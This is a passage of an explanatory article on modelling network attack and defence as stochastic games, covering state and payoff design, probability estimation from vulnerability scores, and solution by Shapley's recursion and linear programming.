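# Stochastic games of cyber attack and defence: state transitions, Nash equilibria and their computation

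## What a stochastic game is and why attacks on networks are modelled as one

A stochastic game, which many computer scientists call a Markov game, is a mathematical model of players who interact repeatedly and whose choices change the situation they face. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and it is now used in economics, operations research, evolutionary biology and computer science. In network security, the players are usually an attacker and a defender, and the state describes the network at one moment, for example by listing the machines the attacker controls. In each round, or stage, both players act and receive payoffs, and the network moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on what both of them did. Given the states, payoffs and probabilities, a researcher can compute how each side should act against an opponent who is also acting well.

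Serious intrusions tend to happen in steps. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024), a review of 80 technical papers, describes the usual course of an "advanced persistent threat", a well-resourced attacker with a particular target. The attacker first gains a foothold on one computer, then moves to others on the network, acquiring higher privileges where needed, and only at the end steals data or does damage. The defender has several opportunities to interrupt this, for example by resetting an account or reinstalling a server. Chance also affects the outcome, since an exploit can fail and a stolen password may no longer work.

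A one-shot game reduces an attack to a single choice for each side, so it gives the wrong value to the early steps. An attacker who has just broken into a public web server may have stolen nothing yet. Nearly all of the gain comes from what the break-in makes possible next, and the defender's best reply depends on how far the attack has gone.

### Games without time, and time without games

A one-shot matrix game is a table of payoffs for two players who each choose once, at the same moment. Suppose an attacker can hit either a web server or a mail server, and a defender has enough staff to watch only one. The table gives the attacker's payoff as the hours of repair work the attack causes.

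| | Defender watches web server | Defender watches mail server |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker hits web server | 0 | 4 |
| Attacker hits mail server | 2 | 0 |

The defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum. No pair of fixed choices is stable in this game. If the attacker always targets the web server, the defender will watch it, and the attacker then does better by targeting the mail server. The defender will then watch the mail server, and the attacker does better by returning to the web server. Each player therefore has to be unpredictable and use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions from which the player draws at random.

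The right probabilities come from making the opponent indifferent. If the attacker hits the web server with probability p, the expected payoff is 2(1 − p) when the defender watches the web server and 4p when the defender watches the mail server. These are equal at p = 1/3, and both then come to 4/3. The same sum for the defender gives a probability of 2/3 for watching the web server. Each strategy is now a best response to the other, meaning that neither player could gain by switching, and a pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. The figure of 4/3 hours is the value of the game. The attacker can guarantee at least that much on average, and the defender can guarantee to lose no more. (The attacker hits the richer target less often, which looks odd until one remembers that the defender is watching it more.)

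Many security problems are general-sum instead, meaning that one player's loss need not equal the other's gain. For example, taking a shop's website offline to clean it costs the defender a morning's sales, but the attacker does not gain that money. Nash equilibria exist in these games too, but there may be several with different payoffs, so a game need not have a single value.

A Markov chain describes change over time without players making decisions. It is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose an office computer is either clean or infected. Each day, a clean machine becomes infected with probability 0.1, and routine maintenance cleans an infected one with probability 0.2. A machine that is clean today is then infected two days from now with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17.

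If one person can choose actions that affect the chain, it becomes a Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, suppose an infected machine costs the defender 1 a day, while reinstalling it costs a total of 2 for that day but leaves it clean the next morning. Waiting is cheaper if the defender counts only today's cost. If the defender also counts later costs, giving each day 0.9 of the weight of the day before, then from an infected start the policy of always waiting costs about 5.1 in total, and the policy of reinstalling whenever the machine is infected costs about 3.5.

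Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, proves that in such problems, with finitely many states and actions and a fixed discount, some strategy that names one action for each state is optimal from any starting state. A defender therefore never needs to randomise against chance alone, but must do so against an opponent who would exploit a predictable choice.

### Putting the two together

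In a stochastic game, each state has its own matrix game, and each cell of the matrix gives the payoffs for that stage and the probabilities of the possible next states. With only one player, the game reduces to a Markov decision process (MDP), and if each player has only one action in each state, the states follow a Markov chain. With one state and no weight on the future, it is an ordinary one-shot game, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

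In the two-server example, suppose a successful hit on the mail server gives the attacker an administrator's password half of the time, and holding the password leads to a further 20 hours of damage on average. Every other outcome ends the episode. If damage in the next stage is weighted by 0.9, the entry of 2 in the table becomes 2 + 0.9 × 1/2 × 20 = 11. The defender should now watch the mail server with probability 11/15, compared with 1/3 in the one-shot game, and the value rises to about 2.9 hours. A defender who kept to the one-shot answer would lose about 7.3 hours to an attacker who noticed. The figure of 20 is assumed here. In a full model, it would be calculated from play in the later state, and Shapley's recursion finds all such figures at once.

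The definition that Lye and Wing (2002), in *Game Strategies in Network Security*, applied to a computer network has seven parts. In letters that are now common they are (S, A¹, A², P, R¹, R², γ), with the attacker as player 1 and the defender as player 2:

- S is a finite set of states.
- A¹ and A² are the players' action sets. The actions on offer may differ from state to state, and doing nothing can be one of them.
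- P is the transition function: P(s′ | s, a¹, a²) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the present state s and the actions a¹ and a².
- R¹ and R² are the payoff functions: Rᵏ(s, a¹, a²) is what player k receives in that stage. In a zero-sum game R² = −R¹.
- γ is the discount factor, the weight on the next stage's payoff relative to this one's.

Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, describe the order of play within a stage. Both players learn the current state, choose their actions independently and simultaneously, and then see each other's actions. The next state is drawn at random from P, and a new stage begins. "Simultaneously" means only that neither player knows the other's choice when making their own. Requiring both players to know the state is a much stronger assumption, since a defender often cannot tell which machines an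 intruder controls. Models that drop this assumption need different methods.

Write rₜᵏ for the payoff that player k receives at stage t. The quantity each player tries to make as large as possible, from a starting state s, is the expected discounted total

vᵏ(s) = E[ r₀ᵏ + γ r₁ᵏ + γ² r₂ᵏ + γ³ r₃ᵏ + … | s₀ = s ].

E is the average over the players' random choices of action and the network's random changes of state. An attacker who causes 10 hours of work at every stage forever has a discounted total of 10/(1 − γ) hours, which is 100 when γ = 0.9. Without discounting, the sum would be infinite, so γ must be below 1 unless the game has a fixed last stage.

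Discounting can represent either impatience or the chance that the game ends, and the second interpretation suits security better. Shapley's original game has no discount factor. As Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, it has a positive chance of ending at every step, whatever the players do. The expected total payoff is therefore finite and can never exceed the largest single payoff divided by the smallest chance of stopping. A discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that the game stops after each stage. On a network, that could represent the chance that the attacker loses interest or that someone replaces the machines.

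### Why the players can forget the past

A strategy might specify the defender's action after each possible sequence of past states and actions, but the number of such sequences grows exponentially with time. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, distinguishes strategies that may use the whole history, strategies that use only the current state and the time, and stationary strategies, which use only the current state. A stationary strategy is short enough to write down because it consists of one mixed strategy per state. For example, if the web server is infected, the defender reinstalls it with probability 0.7 and waits with probability 0.3.

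In discounted games, little is lost by considering only stationary strategies. Suppose the defender uses a stationary strategy. In any given state, the attacker can average over the defender's random choice, so the expected payoff of each attacking action and the probabilities of each next state depend only on the current state and that action. The attacker therefore faces an MDP. Neyman proves that some stationary strategy in such an MDP does as well as any other strategy, including those that use the full history of play. The same holds with the roles reversed. So if neither player can gain by switching to another stationary strategy, neither can gain by switching to one that uses the history of play, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game.

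Such a pair always exists when there are finitely many states, actions and players and γ is below 1. Farina's proof uses a continuous rule that takes any set of stationary strategies and, in each state, shifts some probability towards actions that would do better than the player's current mix. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of strategies unchanged. Under those strategies, no action in any state offers an improvement. From every starting state, v¹ is therefore as high as the attacker can make it given the defender's strategy, and v² is as high as the defender can make it given the attacker's.

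In a game with a known last stage, however, good play usually depends on how much time is left. An attacker who knows that a server goes out of service on Friday has little reason to plant a backdoor on Thursday night. The argument also doesn't rule out other equilibria in which players use memory, for instance to punish each other. Deng and colleagues report the argument that stationary equilibria are preferable because they involve no threats that a player would be unwilling to carry out.

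The modeller can ignore past events only if the state already includes everything about them that still matters. If yesterday's alarm makes tomorrow's attack more likely to fail, the state has to include whether an alarm was raised, and each such addition multiplies the number of states.

### From Shapley to network security

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied the two-player zero-sum case and showed that every such game has a value and that both players have optimal stationary strategies. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. Fink proved in 1964 that stationary equilibria also exist in general-sum games with any finite number of players, and Farina's notes credit Takahashi with the same result in the same year. Filar and Vrieze's textbook *Competitive Markov Decision Processes* (1996) covers the theory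 and methods of computation, including the nonlinear program that Lye and Wing later used.

Syverson (1997), in *A different look at secure distributed computation*, described friendly and hostile nodes in competing, interwoven networks and proposed using game theory to reason about their goals and risks. Lye and Wing credit Syverson with suggesting stochastic games in particular, and they present their own paper as a worked example of the suggestion. By then, Browne had analysed a team defending three hosts against worms as a static game, Burke had used repeated games for information warfare, and McInerney and colleagues had built an automated defence system around what was in effect an MDP. Lye and Wing objected that static models require the analyst to describe the problem at a very high level, where only simple analyses are possible. They instead modelled a general-sum stochastic game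 between an attacker and the administrator of a small network, and computed one equilibrium for it.

By the time of Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues' survey *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (2013), researchers commonly modelled the contest between an intrusion detector and an attacker as a zero-sum stochastic game. However, Collins and colleagues know of little use of game theory of any kind by working defenders.

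### Neighbouring models

Three other kinds of game are common in the same literature. A repeated game is a stochastic game with a single state, so the players face the same payoff table every round. A break-in today cannot make tomorrow's attack easier, though the players may still react to what they remember of earlier rounds.

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other observes and responds. Collins and colleagues find this form common in work on moving target defence, where the defender keeps switching the system's configuration. The attacker in these models knows how often each configuration occurs but not which one is running now. This assumption is reasonable for an attacker who has had weeks to study the target, but less so in the middle of an intrusion, when both sides are acting on incomplete information about each other.

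In FlipIt, two players fight for control of one system. Unlike in the basic stochastic game, either player may move at any instant, and neither knows much about what the other has done. The defender usually cannot tell who is in control but must still decide how often to take the system back. FlipIt therefore captures stealth, which the basic game leaves out by showing both players the state. But because it models only one system, it cannot represent the route from web server to password to stolen files.

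## Building the model: states, actions, transition probabilities and payoffs

Before computing an equilibrium, a modeller has to choose the states, actions, transition probabilities and payoffs for a particular network, and decide how much real time one stage covers.

### States

The most direct description of a network lists the condition of every machine. If all that matters is whether the attacker controls each machine, the state is a row of zeros and ones, so (0, 1, 0) means the attacker holds the second machine of three. A network of n machines then has 2ⁿ states, which is the size of the state space in *Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes* (2010).

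An attacker can also compromise a machine to different degrees. Yang, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Attack-Defense Quantification Based On Game-Theory*, distinguish four conditions: the attacker has no access, can use the machine remotely, has full administrator ("root") control, or has leaked its data. If each machine has k possible conditions, n machines have kⁿ possible states, because any condition of one machine can occur with any condition of the others. Ten machines have 1,024 states with two conditions each and 1,048,576 with four. Twenty machines with four conditions each have more than a trillion.

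The transition table grows faster still, because it needs a probability for every state, every pair of actions and every possible next state. With 1,024 states and five actions per player, the table has about 26 million probabilities, though most of them will be zero. Lye and Wing counted about four billion possible states for one small network.

Nobody writes out such a list in full. Yang and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. It starts from the machines an outsider can reach, moves to their neighbours, and keeps for each neighbour only the state produced by the attacker's most rewarding action. The algorithm is quick but can drop a route that begins with an unrewarding step.

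An attack graph offers a more careful way to shorten the list. It maps the states an intruder can pass through. Each link is one attacking step, and every path ends at the intruder's goal. Security testers used to draw these graphs by hand, which is impractical beyond about a hundred states. In *Automated generation and analysis of attack graphs*, Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002) generated them by computer instead.

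*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) uses a set of variables to describe the state of a network with two target machines. For each machine, six yes-or-no variables record whether it runs each of three services and whether it has each of three weaknesses. Other variables record which machines can connect to each other, which trust each other's users, and whether the intruder has no privileges, user privileges or root privileges on each machine. One more records whether the intrusion alarm has gone off.

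Each attacking step is a rule with preconditions and effects. For example, one attack overflows a memory buffer in the remote-login service, ssh. The intruder needs at least user privileges on the source machine and must not yet have root on the target. The target must be running ssh and be reachable from the source. The attack gives the intruder root on the target and stops ssh there. The researchers passed these rules to a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviour for violations of a stated property, in this case that the intruder never gets root on the database machine without setting off the alarm. An ordinary model checker returns a single violation, so they modified theirs to return all violations.

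The formula kⁿ gives an upper limit, and the number of reachable states can be far smaller. In the 2002 results, reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004), the two-machine example has 91 bits of state, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations, but only 101 of them are reachable from the start. With two more machines and four more attacks, the model has 229 bits and 6,190 reachable states. The program took two hours to build that graph, including five minutes of model checking.

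An attack graph includes no moves by the defender, so it is not yet a game. In Jha and colleagues' example, every step increases the intruder's privileges or the trust between machines, so no path returns to an earlier state. But a defender can return the network to an earlier state by reinstalling a server, and the modeller has to add these transitions. The modeller also has to restore any states omitted from the graph because the intruder could no longer win from them.

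Modellers often merge parts of the attack graph. *Markov Game Modeling of Moving Target Defense for Strategic Detection of Threats* (Chowdhary, Sengupta and colleagues, 2018) groups the nodes of a cloud network's attack graph into four states. It requires every relevant node to belong to exactly one state, so that the model neither counts an exploit twice nor misses one.

### Actions

Chowdhary and colleagues give the attacker one action for each known vulnerability in the current state, plus the option to do nothing. The defender can switch on a monitor for one of those attacks, or none. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026), a platform for training automated defenders, includes a wider range of actions for both sides. Attackers can scan the network, guess passwords or run particular exploits, while defenders can revoke certificates, isolate a server or start decoy services. Hammar links these actions to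 public catalogues of attack and defence techniques kept by the research organisation MITRE.

A list of this kind contains only known attacks. Its length depends on what counts as a single action. If a defender has ten monitors and may switch on any combination, each state's payoff table has 1,024 columns, compared with 11 if the defender may use at most one at a time.

### Transition probabilities

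The easiest way to set transition probabilities is by judgement. *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors* (2022) describes drawing them at random for all feasible transitions or having an expert set them in advance. In the example that Longstaff and Wing reprint, the researchers "arbitrarily assigned" the chance of detecting each attack, including 0.8 for the ssh overflow. They computed that an intruder playing optimally reaches the database undetected with probability 0.2. This is just one minus the assigned 0.8, because the detector cannot pick up anything the intruder does after the ssh overflow.

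Other models require fewer guesses. *A Multi-Resolution Dynamic Game Framework for Cross-Echelon Decision-Making in Cyber Warfare* (2025) represents the attacker's capability with one number, the probability that a move along an unguarded link succeeds. A move along a guarded link always fails.

*Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) bases its transition weights on the layout of the network. Machines drop out of the network, and the weight on losing a particular machine is one minus its degree centrality, which is the share of other machines it connects to. A machine linked to three of ten others gets a weight of 0.7. These weights do not generally add up to 1 across all machines, so a modeller has to rescale them before using them as probabilities.

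Bai and Bai (2025), in *Equilibrium Strategy of Attack and Defense in Computer Networks*, call the choice of transition probabilities in stochastic games "somewhat subjective". They prefer a game in which the defender sends true or false signals about the system, but their multi-stage version still needs a probability of moving from each stage to the next.

#### From a vulnerability score to a probability

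Many modellers start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Part of the rating measures how easy a flaw is to exploit. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, published by the US standards agency, define it as

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

AV (attack vector) describes how close the attacker has to get, AC the complexity of the attack, PR the privileges it requires, and UI whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. In *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2025) drop the factor 8.22 and treat the remaining product as the probability of a successful attack. They do this for flaws with no entry in the public list of vulnerabilities.

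Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet (0.85), with low complexity (0.77), no privileges (0.85) and no help from a user (0.85). The product of these values, which come from the standard, is 0.47. A second flaw requires local access (0.55), a complex attack (0.44) and low-level privileges (0.62), but no help from a user (0.85), so its product is 0.13.

The first flaw has the highest possible value on all four factors, so this formula can never give a probability above 0.47. Dividing the official exploitability score by its maximum, 3.9, would instead give the same flaw a probability of 1. Both methods rank flaws in the same order, but they lead to different games. An attacker who keeps trying to exploit this flaw needs about 2.1 attempts on average under the first method and exactly one under the second.

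Researchers also disagree about which part of the CVSS score to use. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) bases the probability on attack complexity alone. Some earlier models use the whole score, which includes the damage a flaw can do, so they treat more harmful flaws as more likely to be exploited successfully. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) prefers the exploitability part for this reason, and acknowledges that researchers use CVSS to estimate probabilities because they lack better indicators. Chowdhary and colleagues also draw on exploitability scores, and give an unmonitored attack on their directory server a 0.5 probability of success.

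#### Incident data

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) comes closer to a real frequency. It estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, using evidence such as available exploit code and current attacks. Huang and colleagues take the highest of three figures: the EPSS score, a measure called LEV that accumulates past EPSS scores, and a value of 1 if the flaw is in a catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited. If a flaw's EPSS score has been 0.1 in each of six successive 30-day windows, its LEV is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 0.47, which is a lower bound on the chance that somebody has exploited it.

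*An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026) applies EPSS to whole routes through a water-treatment control system. A route succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the attacker reaches the target if any route succeeds. Multiplying the probabilities along a two-step route with a 0.5 chance of success at each step gives 0.25. Three such routes, if independent, would give the attacker a 1 − 0.75³ chance of reaching the target, or about 0.58. The study rates several network devices as almost certain to be compromised because many likely routes lead to them.

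However, EPSS scores differ from the transition probabilities in a stochastic game. A transition probability is the chance that an attack works if the attacker tries it on the modelled network against a particular defence, while EPSS also reflects whether anyone tries. A flaw that is easy to exploit but that few attackers use would get a low score, and a model that used the score directly would treat the attack as difficult.

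Jha and colleagues assign probabilities only to transitions for which they have data. If records suggest that a system in some state takes one transition four times out of ten and another six times, they give these transitions probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. They leave other choices without probabilities and calculate how well the intruder could do by choosing optimally.

#### Simulation

A modeller can also estimate transition probabilities by attacking a copy of the network. Hammar builds a "digital twin", a virtual replica that runs the same software and configuration as the real system, with simulated users and scripted attackers, and estimates the probabilities from its logs of attacks and defensive responses. If an exploit worked in 14 of 20 trials, for example, the estimate would be 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.1.

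An attack or a defensive change can take several minutes in the digital twin, and training an automated defender requires thousands of such actions. Hammar therefore trains the defender on the estimated model, where an action takes milliseconds, and then tests the resulting strategies in the twin. They performed slightly better in the model than in the twin, across tasks that included rerouting traffic and recovering compromised servers. Hammar did not test them on a production network. The scripted attackers also choose from a fixed list of known attacks, so the trials measure how often those attacks work and how the system reacts, but don't cover other methods.

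### Payoffs

A payoff needs a unit. Repair time is easy to measure, but theft would then count for almost nothing, because copying a customer database leaves nothing to repair. Many models therefore score the damage and multiply that score by the value of the asset.

Yang and colleagues define the attacker's payoff as (L − R) × V − αT/t, where L is the damage, R is the part of the damage that the defence can undo, and V is the value of the asset. The last term is the attacker's risk of exposure, which depends on how long the attack takes and on a coefficient α that the modeller must estimate. With damage of 7, recovery of 3, an asset value of 5 and an exposure risk of 4, the attacker receives 16. Without recovery, the attacker would receive 31.

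The actions themselves also cost something. Chowdhary and colleagues subtract the slowdown that each monitor causes. In one state of their game, the attacker's payoffs are:

| | No monitor | Monitor web server | Monitor file server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Exploit web server | 7 | −5 | 10 |
| Exploit file server | 10 | 10 | −7 |

The web server flaw has an impact score of 7, and the defender's cost of monitoring that server is 2. A defender who catches the attack gains 7 − 2 = 5. Watching the file server instead has a cost of 3 and misses the attack, so the defender loses 7 + 3 = 10. By the same rule, the defender should lose 12 if the attack is on the file server while the defender watches the web server, but the published table has 10. *A Markov Game Model for AI-based Cyber Security Attack Mitigation* (2021) uses a similar calculation, with a defence cost of 2 units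 in its example.

In the top row of the table, the attacker gains 2 or 3 by doing nothing because the game is zero-sum, so every loss to the defender has to appear as a gain to the attacker. If the modeller instead records only what each side actually gains or loses, attacking the web server while the defender watches the file server gives the attacker a payoff of 7 and the defender −10. These payoffs don't add up to zero, so the game is general-sum.

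In a single stage, treating the defender's costs as the attacker's gains does not change which attack is best, because the cost of a monitor adds the same amount to every entry in its column, whatever the attacker does. Over several stages it can make a difference, because the attacker's choice affects the next state. In the zero-sum version, the attacker gains by moving the defender into states where monitoring is expensive, even if a real attacker would gain nothing from it. *A Multi-Resolution Dynamic Game Framework* justifies its zero-sum payoffs by arguing that the attacker's gain is often the defender's loss, which is more plausible for theft or sabotage than for the cost of running a monitor.

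Payoffs can also depend on the network's next state, as Collins and colleagues describe. The function R(s, a¹, a²) does not include the next state, so the modeller uses the average payoff over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If a break-in attempt succeeds half of the time, and is worth 8 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, the entry for the attack is 4.

### Stage length and horizon

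Chowdhary and colleagues fix the length of a stage in advance, as most work on moving target defence does. This length affects the transition probabilities and the discount factor. An attack that succeeds with probability 0.1 in each hour succeeds with probability 0.92 over a day of repeated attempts, and an hourly discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.79 for a daily stage. Changing the stage from an hour to a day without converting both numbers therefore changes the game being modelled. Longer stages also give the defender fewer chances to respond.

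Attackers and defenders may not act at the same pace. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the attacker takes a random number of steps while the defender is inactive, and the payoff is the probability of reaching the target before the defender returns. For a route of a given length, this is the probability that the attacker can take at least that many steps in the idle period. If the attacker had a 0.8 chance of completing each successive step in time, a three-step route would succeed with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51.

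The horizon is the number of stages the players take into account. Bai and Bai divide their contest into seven stages and use a discount factor of 0.4, which gives a payoff two stages ahead 0.16 of its full weight. *Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes* gives the game a chance of ending when an attack fails or the attacker does nothing, and this chance can differ between states. A single discount factor can't represent this because it corresponds to the same chance of stopping at every stage, whatever has just happened.

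### A cloud platform as a full example

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) make all of these choices in *A Stochastic Game Model for Cloud Platform Security*, for a platform with a mail server, a file server and a database server. Customers rent virtual machines on the mail and file servers, and the attacker starts outside with no access. The states run from S0, the normal state, to S9, in which the attacker has root on the database server. In the states between, the attacker has gained user, memory or root privileges on a virtual machine, or root on the physical server that hosts it. These ten states are far fewer than a full list would have, partly because each one records only the attacker's latest foothold.

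The model has 17 attacks and 15 defences. The attacker can choose from six attacks in state S0 but has only one in S8. The first attack leads to S1, brings a benefit of 10 and succeeds with probability 0.6, and four defences work against it. The last attack leads to the database, brings a benefit of 7.5 and succeeds with probability 0.4. Li and colleagues derive the attacks' benefits and success probabilities from CVSS.

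The two sides have separate payoffs, so the game is general-sum. Let β be the probability that the defence succeeds, R the gain in the present state, R′ the expected gain in the next, δ the discount factor, and Cₐ and C_d the costs of attacking and defending. The payoffs are then:

attacker: (1 − β)(R + δR′) − βCₐ

defender: βR + (1 − β)(δR′ − C_d)

These formulas include the attacker's cost only when the attack fails, and the defender's cost only when the defence fails. Real costs, such as staff time and slower service, arise whether the action succeeds or fails.

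Several other inputs are assumptions. The paper includes a step for choosing the discount factor but does not give its value. In the larger experiment, all defences have the same three values (0.44, 33.5 and 1.2). To test the recommended strategy, Li and colleagues assume that the platform starts in its first state with probability 0.5, and they spread the remaining probability over six other states. They also assume that the share of the system lost in each state equals that state's share of the attacker's total profit.

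The last assumption oddly makes the platform count as worse off at the start of the attack than at the end, because the loss rate is 0.16 in the first state and only 0.09 in the final one. Li and colleagues calculate a reliability of 87.4% for the recommended defence against a far-sighted attacker, and 86.2% for using every defence at once against an attacker who chooses among the available attacks with equal probability. Against an attacker who looks only at immediate profit, the recommended defence's reliability is 84.1%, slightly below the 84.9% they report for no defence at all. With differences this small, the ranking could easily depend on the assumed loss rates.

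### A two-state game to solve by hand

A much smaller game illustrates the solution methods. A single machine is either Clean or in the state Foothold, meaning an attacker has got in. The game is zero-sum, and each number is the defender's payment to the attacker, so a negative number means the attacker pays the defender. The discount factor is 1/2. The attacker chooses a row and the defender a column, and each cell shows the payment and then the next state.

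**State: Clean**

| | Block | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | −1; Clean | 0; Foothold with probability 1/2, otherwise Clean |
| Wait | 2; Clean | 0; Clean |

**State: Foothold**

| | Scan | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltrate | 0; Clean | 10; Foothold |
| Hide | 4; Foothold | 0; Foothold |

The payments are invented, but they have a plausible interpretation. Blocking traffic costs the defender 2 in lost business. If blocking stops an attack, the attacker loses a tool worth 3, so the net payment is −1. If the defender is idle, an attack gets in half the time.

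Once inside, the attacker can exfiltrate data, which means copying it out of the network, or hide. The defender loses 4 to downtime by scanning. If the attacker is exfiltrating data, the scan catches them and the machine returns to Clean. The defender gains 4 from the catch, which offsets the downtime. An attacker who hides escapes the scan and keeps the foothold. If the defender stays idle, the attacker gains 10 by exfiltrating data and nothing by hiding.

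The transition is random in only one of the eight cells, where P(Foothold | Clean, Attack, Idle) = 1/2. In Clean, the attacker's immediate payoff from waiting is at least as high as from attacking, whatever the defender does. The only reason to attack is the possibility of reaching Foothold, so neither player can work out the best action in Clean without knowing the value of Foothold.

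## Solving zero-sum games: Shapley's recursion and linear programming

In the two-state game, the values of Clean and Foothold depend on each other. Shapley's 1953 paper shows how to compute such values for zero-sum games by iteration. The analyst guesses a value for every state, uses the guesses to turn each state into an ordinary payoff table, solves the tables, and uses the resulting values as the next guesses. The guesses converge to the true values from any starting point. Because every round requires solving one-stage games, this section first explains how to solve a single table.

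### The minimax theorem

Let aᵢⱼ be what the defender pays the attacker when the attacker chooses row i and the defender chooses column j. If the attacker plays row i with probability pᵢ and the defender plays column j with probability qⱼ, the expected payment is Σᵢⱼ pᵢaᵢⱼqⱼ. A cautious attacker chooses p so that even the worst column pays as much as possible. A cautious defender chooses q so that even the attacker's best row pays as little as possible. The attacker's guaranteed gain clearly can't exceed the defender's guaranteed limit. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that the two are equal:

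max over p of min over q of Σᵢⱼ pᵢaᵢⱼqⱼ = min over q of max over p of Σᵢⱼ pᵢaᵢⱼqⱼ.

This common figure is the value of the game, and the strategies that achieve it form a Nash equilibrium.

The two-server game from the first section gives a picture of why this is true. Each mixed strategy of the defender produces a pair of numbers: the attacker's expected payoff from hitting the web server and from hitting the mail server. Always watching the web server gives (0, 2), always watching the mail server gives (4, 0), and mixing gives the points on the straight line between them. To hold the attacker to some level w, the defender needs a point where both numbers are at most w. For small w there is none. As w rises, the first such point appears at (4/3, 4/3), when w reaches 4/3. Every point on the line satisfies

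1/3 × (web payoff) + 2/3 × (mail payoff) = 4/3,

and the weights 1/3 and 2/3 are the attacker's equilibrium strategy. They earn 4/3 whatever the defender does.

The same idea works for a table of any size. Suppose the defender cannot hold the attacker to some level w. Each q gives a list of expected payoffs, one per row, and these lists form a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. The lists with every entry at most w form another convex set, and by assumption the two sets do not meet. A flat surface therefore separates them, which means there are weights, one per row, that give every list in the first set a higher weighted total than any list in the second. No weight can be negative, because the second set includes lists with arbitrarily large negative entries, which a negative weight would turn into arbitrarily large totals. Rescaled to add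 up to 1, the weights are a mixed strategy that earns the attacker more than w against every q. For every w, then, either the defender can hold the attacker to w or the attacker can guarantee more than w, so the two players' best guarantees are equal.

### The linear program and its dual

To find the strategies, the analyst solves a linear program (LP). Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, sets out the two programs. The attacker's is:

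maximise u, subject to Σᵢ pᵢaᵢⱼ ≥ u for every column j, Σᵢ pᵢ = 1 and all pᵢ ≥ 0.

Here u is the payoff the attacker can count on, whichever column the defender picks. The defender's program is:

minimise w, subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼqⱼ ≤ w for every row i, Σⱼ qⱼ = 1 and all qⱼ ≥ 0.

The two programs are duals, so each constraint in one corresponds to a variable in the other. For any p and q that satisfy the constraints, u ≤ Σᵢⱼ pᵢaᵢⱼqⱼ ≤ w. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the programs have the same optimal value if both have feasible solutions. They always do, because any mixed strategy satisfies the constraints if u is low enough or w is high enough, so the minimax theorem follows. Standard solvers return the solutions to both programs, so a single run gives both players' strategies.

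If the value is positive, substituting xⱼ = qⱼ/w shortens the defender's program. Minimising w becomes maximising the sum of the xⱼ, subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≤ 1 for every row. In the two-server game, the constraints are 4x₂ ≤ 1 and 2x₁ ≤ 1, and the solution is x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/4. These sum to 3/4, so the value is the reciprocal, 4/3, and the defender watches the web server with probability 1/2 × 4/3 = 2/3. If the value might not be positive, the analyst can first add a constant to every payoff, which raises the value by that constant and leaves the best strategies unchanged.

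In October 1947, George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who replied with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his own minimax theorem. Deriving minimax from duality is easy, as shown above. Dantzig's classic proof that minimax implies duality has a gap, and von Stengel gives a complete proof.

A two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), in which neither player has a stable fixed choice, can be solved by formula instead of the LP. With D = a + d − b − c, the value is (ad − bc)/D, the attacker plays the top row with probability (d − c)/D, and the defender plays the left column with probability (d − b)/D.

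### Shapley's step

Suppose that v(s) is the current guess at the value of each state s. Each cell of a state's table then receives the immediate payoff plus the discounted average of the guesses for the next state. The new guess for the state is the value of that table:

(Tv)(s) = val[ R(s, a¹, a²) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a¹, a²) v(s′) ].

Here val is the value of the table whose rows are the attacker's actions a¹ and columns are the defender's actions a². Sorin, in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, calls T the Shapley operator and describes it as playing the game once and adding an evaluation of the new state to the payoff. The recursion applies T repeatedly. In an MDP, which has only one player, val becomes a maximum and the procedure is ordinary value iteration.

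The proof that this works uses the fact that if two tables of the same size differ by at most d in every cell, their values differ by at most d. An optimal attacker strategy for the first table, used in the second, guarantees the attacker at least the first table's value minus d. Swapping the tables gives the bound in the other direction.

Now take two sets of guesses, v and w, and let ‖v − w‖ be their largest difference in any state. In each cell the immediate payoffs are identical, and the averages of future values differ by at most ‖v − w‖ before discounting. The tables therefore differ by at most γ‖v − w‖ in any cell, and so

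‖Tv − Tw‖ ≤ γ‖v − w‖.

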